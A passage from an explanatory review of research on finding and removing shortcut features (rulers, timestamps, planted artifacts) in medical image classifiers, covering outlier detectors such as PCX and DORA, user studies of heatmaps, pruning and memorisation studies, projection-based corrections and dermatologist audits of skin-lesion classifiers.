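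*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* also tests whether relevance scores are a better basis for prototypes than activations. The researchers fitted prototypes to one animal class and checked whether the log-likelihood identified images of related animals as outliers. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier looks more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing would give 50%. For three networks, the AUC was between 71% and 83% with relevance scores, and between 54% and 58% with the highest activations. Relevance scores are clearly better on this test, but an image of another species is a different kind of outlier from an image that the network classified correctly for an unusual reason.

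### Cats in cartons

Whether a strategy counts as an outlier also depends on how many prototypes the developer uses. Suppose 5% of the melanoma images in the example have rulers, and the developer adds a third prototype that ends up centred on them. An image at that centre now scores about 2.5 instead of −26 and no longer stands out. If half of the images had rulers, it would score about 4.8, higher than the ordinary image's score.

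Similarly, the cats in cartons were outliers only while the class had few prototypes. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cats got one of their own, even though the network and the photographs had not changed.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* lists the cats among the correlations that the network exploits as shortcuts, along with dogs beside tennis balls and white wolves behind fences. Whether a correlation counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. If it labels holiday photographs, a cat sitting in something brown and square is fair evidence of a carton, but in a warehouse that sorts packaging, that cue would be useless and sometimes harmful. Someone who knows the intended use therefore has to interpret the flag.

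Adding prototypes helps with some rare strategies more than others, because estimating a covariance matrix becomes unstable with few data points, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A shortcut found in a tenth of the images can easily get its own prototype and become "typical", while a valid sign found in only a handful probably can't and will still look like an outlier.

### Comparing neurons

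Concept clustering uses the columns of the table. Two neurons are close if the network relies on them for the same images. Pahde and colleagues computed the cosine distance between every pair of neurons and used the UMAP algorithm to draw the result as a flat map, where neurons with similar roles lie near one another. A reviewer can look for isolated neurons on the map, or an algorithm such as the Local Outlier Factor can find points whose surroundings are much emptier than their neighbours'. The reviewer then tries to name the concept behind each isolated neuron.

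Outlier detection works only if the network has more neurons than it needs, so that several respond to each common concept and form a group. Any neuron unlike the others is then an outlier, which would include a neuron that responds to rulers, but also the only neuron that responds to a rare sign of disease.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, compare neurons by how they respond to each other's preferred inputs. They first split a dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that activates a given neuron most. Using several blocks avoids relying on a single extreme image. For example, the image that most activated one network's "Siberian husky" output belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs. They then measure how strongly each neuron in a pair responds, on average, to its own preferred images and to the other's. The distance between neurons i and j is

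> d(i, j) = √(1 − cos(rᵢⱼ, rⱼᵢ)) / √2

where rᵢⱼ holds the average activations of i and j on the images that i prefers, and rⱼᵢ holds their activations on the images that j prefers. Suppose neuron i averages 5 on its own images and 4 on j's, and neuron j does the reverse. The two lists are then (5, 4) and (4, 5), the cosine is about 0.98 and the distance is about 0.11. If each neuron averages 5 on its own images and 0 on the other's, the cosine is 0 and the distance is about 0.71. A neuron that is far from nearly all the others is an outlier.

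Researchers often don't have the data a network was trained on, so DORA can also generate images that strongly activate a neuron. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Bykov and colleagues show why this can matter with a neuron that responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, has no *Star Wars* images, so the photographs that most strongly activate the neuron suggest the wrong concept. Similarly, if a hospital's reference set contains no acral melanomas, a reviewer examining a neuron that responds to the ridge pattern will see only the nearest substitutes and may well take the neuron for an artifact detector.

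A shortcut can also show up as two neurons that are surprisingly close. Brooms and safes look nothing alike, but in one ImageNet network the outputs for "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to some of the same images, all of which had watermarks.

To test the method, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of everyday objects and ten classes of handwritten digits. They then gave five standard outlier-detection algorithms the distances between the network's 210 outputs and checked whether the algorithms picked out the ten digits. Averaged over the five algorithms, the AUC was 0.90 using real images and 0.89 using generated ones, compared with 0.80 for a distance based on ordinary correlation. The AUC varied widely between algorithms, from 0.67 to 1.00 with the real images.

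The digits stand in for unwanted concepts in this test, but recognising them was part of the network's task. All ten outputs were valid but unlike the other 200. A high score therefore shows that the method can flag valid features when they are unusual, the same problem a reviewer faces with rare signs of disease. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the outliers they found in practice were unique concepts relevant to the task, though they say outliers often turned out to be undesirable.

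### Artifacts in four medical datasets

Pahde and colleagues applied these methods to four kinds of medical data. Besides the skin images, they used 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract from HyperKvasir, which they divided into diseased and not diseased. They also used 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert to train networks to recognise an enlarged heart. The fourth dataset, PTB-XL, has 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs), each a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity from 12 leads.

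The images already contained band-aids, rulers, skin markers, insertion tubes from the endoscope and pacemakers. The researchers planted one more artifact in each dataset, always in a single class:

- a black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of the melanoma images
- a timestamp in 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease
- extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart
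- constant noise in the first second of one lead, in 50% of the ECGs of patients with a thickened left heart chamber (left ventricular hypertrophy)

The researchers confirmed that the networks had learned to use all four planted artifacts as shortcuts by adding each one to every test case in its dataset. The accuracy of the ResNet50 networks fell from 87% to 28% on skin images, from 97% to 60% on endoscopy images and from 81% to 42% on X-rays. On the ECGs, overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly detected the thickened chamber in 43% of the patients who didn't have it, up from almost none.

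The table shows what the methods found, mostly in ResNet50 and VGG16, an older image network. A dash means the researchers describe no result for that combination.

| Artifact | Clustering images by internal relevance | Clustering neurons by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruler** | Outlier group | Outlier neurons | – |
| **Band-aid** | Outlier group | Outlier neurons | – |
| **Skin marker** | Outlier group | – | – |
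| **Insertion tube** | Group, but not an outlier | Group, but not a clear outlier | Own prototype |
| **Pacemaker** | Outlier group | Outlier neurons | No clear prototype |
| **Microscope circle (planted, 20%)** | Outlier group | Outlier neurons | Own prototype |
| **Timestamp (planted, 10%)** | Outlier group | Group, but not a clear outlier | Own prototype |
| **Brightness (planted, 10%)** | Outlier group | Not found | Own prototype |
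| **ECG noise (planted, 50%)** | Group, but not an outlier | Outlier neurons, with conflicting accounts | Own prototype |

DORA also found the ruler in the melanoma class, along with white hair. The main text gives the ECG noise as an example of a shortcut that may not appear among the outlier neurons, but this conflicts with the appendix, which describes a group of outlier neurons that clearly focus on it.

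Pahde and colleagues conclude that the methods together detected every artifact they considered, but that the choice of method is crucial. The table supports this, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. They identified the groups by inspecting maps and example images, and they give no hit rate for this step. A developer who doesn't know which artifacts are present can't choose the right method in advance, and would have to run all of them and review everything they flag.

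### Shortcuts too common to stand out

The ECG noise shows most clearly why a shortcut may not look like an outlier. Half of the recordings in the affected class contained the noise, so relying on it was normal for that class. The affected recordings formed a coherent group, but the group was an ordinary part of the map. PCX was more useful here because it describes typical strategies as well as unusual ones. One of its prototypes relied on the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings in the class, the same share that the researchers had altered.

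Shortcuts that affect the same share of images can differ in how easy they are to recognise. The timestamp and the extra brightness each affected 10% of a class, and in both cases the images formed a clear outlier group. Among the neurons, however, the timestamp produced a recognisable group, while the brightness produced nothing that stood out. Even when the researchers used PCX to find the neurons involved in the brightness shortcut, the example images revealed little about it. A timestamp is easy to name, but a reviewer looking at a row of slightly pale X-rays may not realise that they share this paleness.

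PCX failed to isolate some shortcuts too. It found no clear prototype for the pacemakers. That shortcut was spread over several strategies, and one neuron that seemed to respond to pacemakers had high relevance across all the prototypes. The researchers also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on the endoscopy images with timestamps. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when every test image had a timestamp, so it relied heavily on the shortcut. Yet none of its prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp. Features with clinical meaning dominated, so an expert who reviewed the prototypes could easily have approved the network.

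A common shortcut can make a strange image look normal. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, a blurry photograph from an unrelated collection passed as a typical "Windsor tie". Many training images of ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with the class.

Given these failures, an empty list of outliers may mean that the network has no shortcuts, or that its main shortcut is so common that it counts as normal. Experts would catch some of these common shortcuts by also reviewing the typical strategies, but this would take more of their time.

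### From one verdict to many images

Once a person has decided that a flagged group shows an artifact, Pahde and colleagues use the group to search for more examples. They train a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on the flagged images from its activations on others. This gives a direction in the network's internal space, called a concept activation vector. Each remaining image gets a score:

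> s = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₘaₘ

The a values are the image's activations in a layer with m neurons, and the h values are the weights of the direction. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

The researchers measured how well the scores rank images with an artifact above those without, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For rulers in one layer of ResNet50, the direction reached 0.92 and the best single neuron 0.70. The choice of layer sometimes mattered even more. For pacemakers in VGG16, average precision was 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one. Some of the highest-scoring images without an artifact label contained a ruler or pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed.

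The procedure works equally well for any concept the network represents clearly, so if a reviewer wrongly labelled the blueish tint an artifact, the search would collect other blue lesions and label them for correction too. The same paper then suppresses the labelled artifacts, so a wrong label would affect the network itself.

### Looking for shortcuts nobody suspects

A planted shortcut is a fair test only if the people searching for it don't know what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built their experiments around this condition in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each of three datasets: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds.

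They also checked that each network used its shortcut. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and counted how many switched to the class with the planted artifact. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every artifact.

They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, made with four methods. The second was TCAV, a concept test in which a user supplies example images of a concept and measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

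When the researchers knew what to look for, they could confirm it with most of these tools. They measured the visual similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one that highlights only the tag. On this measure, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them. The researchers had difficulty detecting the blurred background with either kind of explanation, even when they knew it was there.

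To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared heatmaps from the spurious and normal networks on images without it. If the heatmaps look alike, nothing would alert the user. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. This doesn't quite follow from the numbers alone, since by their own rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak similarity, so three of the four methods did give different heatmaps for the two networks. But a user normally has only one network, so they couldn't make this comparison.

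The heatmaps also gave false alarms. The normal network did not use the tag on hand X-rays, yet its heatmaps for tagged images scored 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to the ideal picture of a network that relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a real shortcut but also the most prone to this error. An expert who sees a highlighted ruler could therefore reject a network that does not use rulers. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

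### The study with 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
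|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap (SmoothGrad)** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept test (TCAV)** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Ranked training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **None** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, people who had not been told about shortcuts gave the spurious model a median rating of 4, the same as the normal one. Any of the three explanations lowered that to 3, which is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. People who saw ranked training images also gave the normal model a 3, so they were no more suspicious of the spurious model than of the normal one. The only group whose median fell below 3 had been told about possible shortcuts and had used TCAV.

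The study is good evidence that people can't be relied on to notice an unknown shortcut from a heatmap. It is weaker evidence about clinical experts, because the task involved dog breeds and the participants were not chosen for their knowledge of dogs. A radiologist who sees a hospital tag highlighted has more reason to object than a volunteer who sees an odd stripe.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion, arguing that some of these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation in that setting.

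With the heatmaps and concept tests in the 2022 study, a user had to pick the right image or think of the right concept. Outlier detectors were designed to remove that burden by searching the whole dataset. The 2025 experiments by Pahde and colleagues suggest that this can help with artifacts that are hard to see. Extra brightness, like the blurred background, has no outline to highlight, yet the brightened X-rays formed a clear outlier group. However, the researchers knew that they had brightened them. Answering the 2022 study directly would require giving the same maps to reviewers who haven't been told what was planted.

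### Valid strategies flagged by mistake

Tests with planted shortcuts mainly measure whether a detector finds the shortcuts. A clinic would also need to know how many rare but valid strategies the detector flags, and the experiments give very little information about that.

The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues measured are a different error, in which the heatmap highlighted an artifact the network did not use. When a network uses a rare but valid strategy, it really does rely on an unusual feature, and the detector correctly flags it. The mistake happens if someone then treats that feature as a shortcut. A perfectly faithful heatmap would prevent those false alarms but not this mistake.

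Pahde and colleagues report which artifacts each method found, but not how many of the flagged groups were valid. One strategy that might be valid is PCX's finding that some predictions of benign moles relied on "red skin". They call this interesting but don't say whether it is an artifact. The redness might come from a camera's colour balance, from irritated skin or from the moles themselves, and each would call for a different verdict. This strategy was a prototype, not an outlier, so a person reviewing only outliers would have missed it.

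The digit test by Bykov and colleagues comes closest to measuring how well a detector finds valid features, since every feature it had to find was valid. The average AUC was 0.90, which gives no reason to expect a detector to miss valid features because they are valid. This result can't be converted into an error rate for medicine, because handwritten digits differ from photographs far more than one sign of melanoma differs from another.

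To count these mistakes, researchers need cases in which a network demonstrably relies on a rare feature that is valid for the task. Planted artifacts can't serve as such cases because they are spurious by design. A detector that finds every planted shortcut could still produce a list made up mostly of valid strategies, as in the calculation with 50 rare shortcuts and 100 rare valid strategies, and researchers wouldn't know without this count.

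## What is lost when rare valid behaviour is removed

If experts wrongly label a rare valid strategy a shortcut, the developer will probably try to remove it from the network. The most direct way to measure the harm would be to stop a network from using a sign of disease that experts have confirmed, then count the diagnoses it gets wrong. Researchers have done something similar with everyday photographs by removing the rare training images that networks had memorised.

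### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory that an accurate model has to fit rare cases. Measuring memorisation directly means retraining a network many times without each image, which would have taken millions of training runs. They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and gave every training image a score:

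> memorisation = (share of networks trained with the image that label it correctly) − (share of networks trained without it that label it correctly)

The same subtraction, applied to the label of a test image, shows how much one training image helps with one test image.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Many other images are dispensable. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded how often a network misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly, and used these counts to leave out a significant fraction of the training data without losing accuracy.

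In a second, more precise experiment, Feldman and Zhang used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They looked for memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. They then retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set.

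| | Trained on everything | Trained without the paired images |
|---|---|---|
| **All 10,000 test images** | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| **The 888 paired test images** | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 images. Their drop was large partly because of how the researchers chose them, but it shows how a large loss on a few cases can look small overall.

Some of the pairs have little to do with rare subgroups. The strongest influences, above 40 points, almost always came from photographs that were near-duplicates or were taken together. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same set. In a medical collection, two photographs of the same patient's lesion could produce a similarly strong influence, even if the network had learned nothing general about a rare sign.

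### Removing part of the network

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) kept the training data and removed weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections between neurons. This is called pruning, and developers use it to make networks small enough for devices such as phones. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

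| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Test images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76.7% | – | – |
| **30%** | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| **50%** | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| **70%** | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| **90%** | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected unevenly if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. At the 5% significance threshold used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would qualify by chance, so the 68 at the lowest level could be mostly chance. The 170 at the next level are harder to attribute to chance, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. On average, the classes that did worse lost more accuracy than the others gained.

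The last column counts images whose most common label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. A changed label is not necessarily a new error, because the unpruned networks were right on only about 40% of a sample of these images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, some affected by pruning and some not. Of the affected images, 44% required a choice between closely similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label in the dataset, also compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore removed some fine distinctions along with some worthless memorisation, which fits Feldman's argument that a learner can't easily keep one without the other.

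Both studies used everyday photographs, and neither removed a strategy that someone had judged to be a shortcut. Later correction methods are more selective, but they can also remove valid features.

### Suppressing whatever the approved images do not use

A developer can act against shortcuts before anyone has found one. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who receives a network from someone else and has only a few images to check it with. The network relies on a copyright tag to recognise horses, but none of the user's images has a tag, so every explanation of its predictions looks sensible. The paper's method weakens any part of the network that it does not use on these approved images.

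For each connection, the method balances two aims: preserving the network's explanations on the approved images and making the network less sensitive to everything else. In its simplest form, it chooses the new weight w that minimises

> E[a²](w − w₀)² + λw²

Here w₀ is the old weight, a is the activation of the neuron that feeds the connection, E averages over the approved images, and λ sets how strongly to suppress. Setting the derivative to zero gives

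> w = w₀ × E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The table applies this to invented figures. Here λ = 0.1, and each neuron's activation is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise.

| Neuron responds to | Approved images with the feature | Share of the weight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour of the lesion** | 90% | 90% |
| **Ruler** | None | 0% |
| **Parallel ridge pattern** | None | 0% |
| **Parallel ridge pattern** | 1% | 9% |

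If the approved images include no acral melanomas, the method removes the ridge pattern as thoroughly as it removes the ruler. Even if an expert has seen the pattern in 1% of the images and approved it, only 9% of the weight remains, because the formula depends on how often a neuron is active, not on expert approval.

A single neuron may serve both an approved strategy and a hidden one, so Linhardt and colleagues also developed a version that works with directions in activation space. It keeps the directions along which the approved images vary most and weakens the rest. A rare sign contributes little to that variation, so this version is likely to weaken it too.

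The researchers report that their method strongly reduced reliance on hidden shortcuts and raised accuracy on new data. A user could protect the ridge pattern by adding more examples of it. If it appeared in 20% of the approved images, two thirds of the weight would remain. But this only works for signs the user already knows about and has images of.

### Projecting out a direction

When someone has identified an artifact, a developer can target its direction inside the network, the concept activation vector. Projection removes an image's activation along that direction each time the network makes a prediction, without retraining. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write it as

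> a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where a is the list of activations for one image, v is the artifact's direction with length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artifact. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the image lies from that average along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount.

The method assumes that all other concepts are at right angles to v. To illustrate what can go wrong, Bareeva and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles in showjumping photographs. Stripes are valid evidence for a zebra, even though a hurdle's stripes are misleading evidence for a horse.

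Suppose, with invented numbers, that one neuron responds to poles and another to stripes, that the hurdle direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that z is zero. A horse picture with a hurdle has activations of (0.6, 0.8), and projection reduces both to zero, as intended. A zebra picture with no hurdle has activations of (0, 1), and projection changes them to (−0.48, 0.36), so only 36% of the stripe signal remains. In general, a concept keeps 1 − c² of its strength, where c is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the artifact's (0.8 in this example).

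Bareeva and colleagues found such overlaps in trained networks. In a network that classified skin lesions, the direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches in images without reflections. They note that these features could matter for the diagnosis.

They also measured the damage on computer-generated birds of two classes. They added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so the network learned to answer "class 1" whenever the box was present. Projecting out the box's direction raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered accuracy on images without it from 98.8% to 40.1%. That direction overlapped with the features of class 1, and a network that answered "class 0" every time would get the same scores.

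### Correcting only some predictions

Reactive correction applies the projection only when a specified condition holds. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. A rule then determines which artifacts, if any, to remove, and the later layers run again with the corrected activations. The condition might be that the network predicted a certain class, that a detector found the artifact, that the artifact has a high relevance score, or that the network used a known bad strategy. A domain expert could also decide case by case. Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two conditions, separately and together.

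In the hurdle example, the rule could remove the hurdle direction only when the network predicts "horse". The network could then still use the stripes in a picture it already recognises as a zebra.

The table shows results for skin lesions, where the researchers suppressed reflections, band-aids and skin markers. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on images without these artifacts, and the second is accuracy when every test image has an added reflection. The reactive version required both the predicted class and the detector to match.

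| Network | No correction | Projection on every image | Reactive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18** | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| **VGG16** | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
| **EfficientNet-B0** | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

The reactive version avoided nearly all the damage to clean images, but it often left the shortcut in place. For VGG16, projecting every image raised accuracy on reflections by almost 37 points, while the reactive version raised it by about 7. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when they should. They also warn that the correction can still damage valid concepts in the images it changes.

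The class condition works for the zebra because the two meanings of stripes belong to different classes. It would not help with the blueish tint in the melanoma images, because a scanner's tint and a blue-white veil could both push the network towards "melanoma". The artifact detector would have to tell them apart, using labels from the experts.

### Four corrections on medical data

In their 2025 experiments, Pahde and colleagues compared four ways of removing the artifacts they had planted:

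- **RRR** retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the part of the image where the artifact lies.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains it with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact's internal direction.
- **P-ClArC** projects out the direction on every image, without retraining.
- **rP-ClArC** is the reactive version of that projection.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 on clean test images, followed by its accuracy when every test image contains the artifact.

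| Method | Skin (microscope circle) | Endoscopy (timestamp) | Chest X-ray (brightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| **RRR** | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | – |
| **RR-ClArC** | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| **P-ClArC** | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| **rP-ClArC** | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

The researchers did not use RRR on the X-rays because extra brightness has no location to mark. RR-ClArC did best on these images, with almost no loss on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues point out that retraining lets a network learn another strategy to replace the one it loses, while projection does not.

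Projecting every image lowered scores by 14 points on clean endoscopy images and 9 points on clean X-rays. On skin images, VGG16 fell from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. The proposed explanation for such losses is "collateral damage", in which suppressing the artifact also suppresses valid concepts entangled with it.

The results also depend on the type of network. On the vision transformer, RR-ClArC left accuracy on endoscopy images with timestamps unchanged at 42%, even though the measured sensitivity to the timestamp's direction fell from 0.45 to 0.00. A developer who checked only the sensitivity would have concluded that the shortcut was gone.

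Pahde and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders for future work. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so a developer could remove the model's use of rulers without affecting other concepts. That would reduce unintended damage, but it would not protect against an expert's mistake. If the blue-white veil had its own feature and an expert wrongly called it an artifact, the developer could remove it more completely than with today's methods.

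### How an average hides both errors

The planted ECG noise barely lowered average accuracy, so average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a correction has worked. The second and third columns show results when every recording contains the noise.

| Method | Average accuracy | Healthy chambers wrongly called thickened |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 94% | 43% |
| **RRR** | 95% | 32% |
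| **RR-ClArC** | 96% | 9% |
| **P-ClArC and rP-ClArC** | 96% | 2% |

On recordings without the noise, all of these networks had an average accuracy of 96% and almost no such false alarms. Average accuracy probably dropped so little because the dataset has 23 conditions and the noise affected only one of them. If accuracy is an average over all 23, a 43% error rate on one condition lowers the average by at most 43/23, or about 1.9 points. After RRR, the average was only one point below normal, but the network still gave a false alarm for almost a third of the patients without the condition.

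The removal of a valid strategy can be just as hard to notice. The ISIC2019 test set had about 2,500 skin images. Suppose a fifth of them are melanomas, and 4 in 100 of those show the parallel ridge pattern, the rough upper estimate for white patients. About 20 images would then depend on the pattern. If a correction made the network miss all of them, accuracy would fall by 0.8 points, less than the one-point drop on clean skin images with RR-ClArC, the most successful method on ResNet50.

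An average can even hide the fact that a network has stopped telling diseases apart. In experiments by Bareeva and colleagues, EfficientNet-B0 still had an accuracy of 51.5% on clean skin images after projection, but its F1 score had fallen from 82.0% to 8.5%. For each class, F1 combines the share of cases that the network finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. If the network gave every lesion the label of one class that made up 51.5% of the images, F1 would be 2 × 0.515 / 1.515, or about 0.68, for that class and zero for the other seven. The average over all eight classes would be 8.5%, which matches the reported score. The corrected network therefore probably gave every lesion the same label, presumably that of an ordinary mole, and missed every melanoma.

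To catch both errors, developers would need to report accuracy separately for images with the artifact, images without it and images with each rare valid sign. An ordinary test set has too few images with each rare sign. With 20 ridge-pattern images, a fall from 18 correct answers to 15 could easily be due to chance. Someone would have to collect more cases deliberately, and a clinician would have to say which signs to collect.

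## How clinicians audit the features a model uses

Clinicians have to find out which signs a network uses before they can say which ones it should keep. Heatmaps help little with skin lesions, because colour, pigment pattern and redness often appear in the same place. Some researchers instead show clinicians counterfactual images and ask them to name what changed.

### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

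In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers on telling melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an early version of a classifier later cleared for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition but uses three networks instead of 90. The developers of some other systems declined to share them. A journal version of the paper appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

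For each lesion, a generator (a separate neural network) made two altered copies, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The researchers trained the generator to keep a sum of three penalties low:

> total penalty = R + 3S + T

R is high when another network, the discriminator, can tell the altered copy from a real photograph. S is high when the original can't be recovered from the copy. T is high when the classifier's output is far from the target, which was 0.05 for the benign copy and 0.95 for the malignant one. The method's inventors had suggested a weight of 100 for S, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it step by step to 3, until people could see the differences. How much a pair differs therefore depends on this weight as well as on the classifier.

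They also fixed a fault that matters for finding shortcuts. In the original method, the discriminator compared each copy with real images that had received the same prediction. If the images called malignant contained more rulers, training would have pushed the generator to draw rulers even for a classifier that ignored them. The new discriminator avoids this by comparing copies with real images regardless of their prediction. Comparing the two copies with each other rather than with the original also cancels out any change that the generator makes to every image.

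The researchers used dermoscopic images (taken through a dermatoscope) from ISIC and ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. A lesion stayed in the audit only if, for all five classifiers, its copies got the intended predictions and looked free of faults. This left 92 photographs, and the researchers took 100 dermoscopic images to match. Across the five classifiers, these 192 images gave 960 pairs.

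Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined the pairs independently. They didn't know which copy the classifier had labeled malignant, or which classifier was involved. This blinding was especially important because both had co-written the paper. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then recorded what differed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs each. The team then grouped similar descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, though the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so one person would need about 24 hours for all 960.

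A feature's score is the share of readings in which it differed in a given direction. The researchers counted a feature as pointing towards "malignant" if readers found more of it in the malignant copy at least twice as often as in the benign copy. Suppose two readers each examine 100 pairs and between them record pinker skin in the malignant copy 60 times and in the benign copy 25 times. The scores are 30% and 12.5%, so pinkness points towards malignant. If the benign count were 35, the researchers would assign no direction.

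### What the dermatologists found

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. The table gives the main features and the researchers' comparison with medical practice.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Darker lesion** | Towards malignant, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Same direction |
| **More colours in the lesion** | Usually towards malignant | Same direction |
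| **Atypical pigment network** | Towards malignant in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Same direction |
| **Blue-white veil** | Towards malignant, mostly in SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| **Brown spots on the surrounding skin** | Varies by classifier | In no established guideline |
| **Hair** | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | No established use |
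| **Grooves or a net-like texture in the surrounding skin** | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| **Pinker surrounding skin** | Varies by classifier | No established use |

SIIM-ISIC is of particular interest because Pahde and colleagues listed a blueish tint among their artifacts. The dermatologists found that this classifier responded to the blue-white veil, and to darker images and cooler colours across the whole picture. They recorded the veil and the colour shift as separate features. A classifier can therefore use both a real sign and a camera effect that resembles it, and a single label such as "blue" would not distinguish them.

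DeGrave and colleagues measured how often each dermatologist and the classifier picked the same image as more likely to be malignant. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two images in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so a reader who agreed with the classifier on 75% of pairs would get a kappa of 0.5, and one who agreed on 40% would get −0.2. Kappa was generally positive, but ModelDerm's was negative on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on, and low on photographs. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate.

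This kappa compares a person with a classifier, so it doesn't measure whether the two dermatologists agreed. In his doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that they typically agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction, but differed in how often they noted it. He advises against reading much into small differences in the scores.

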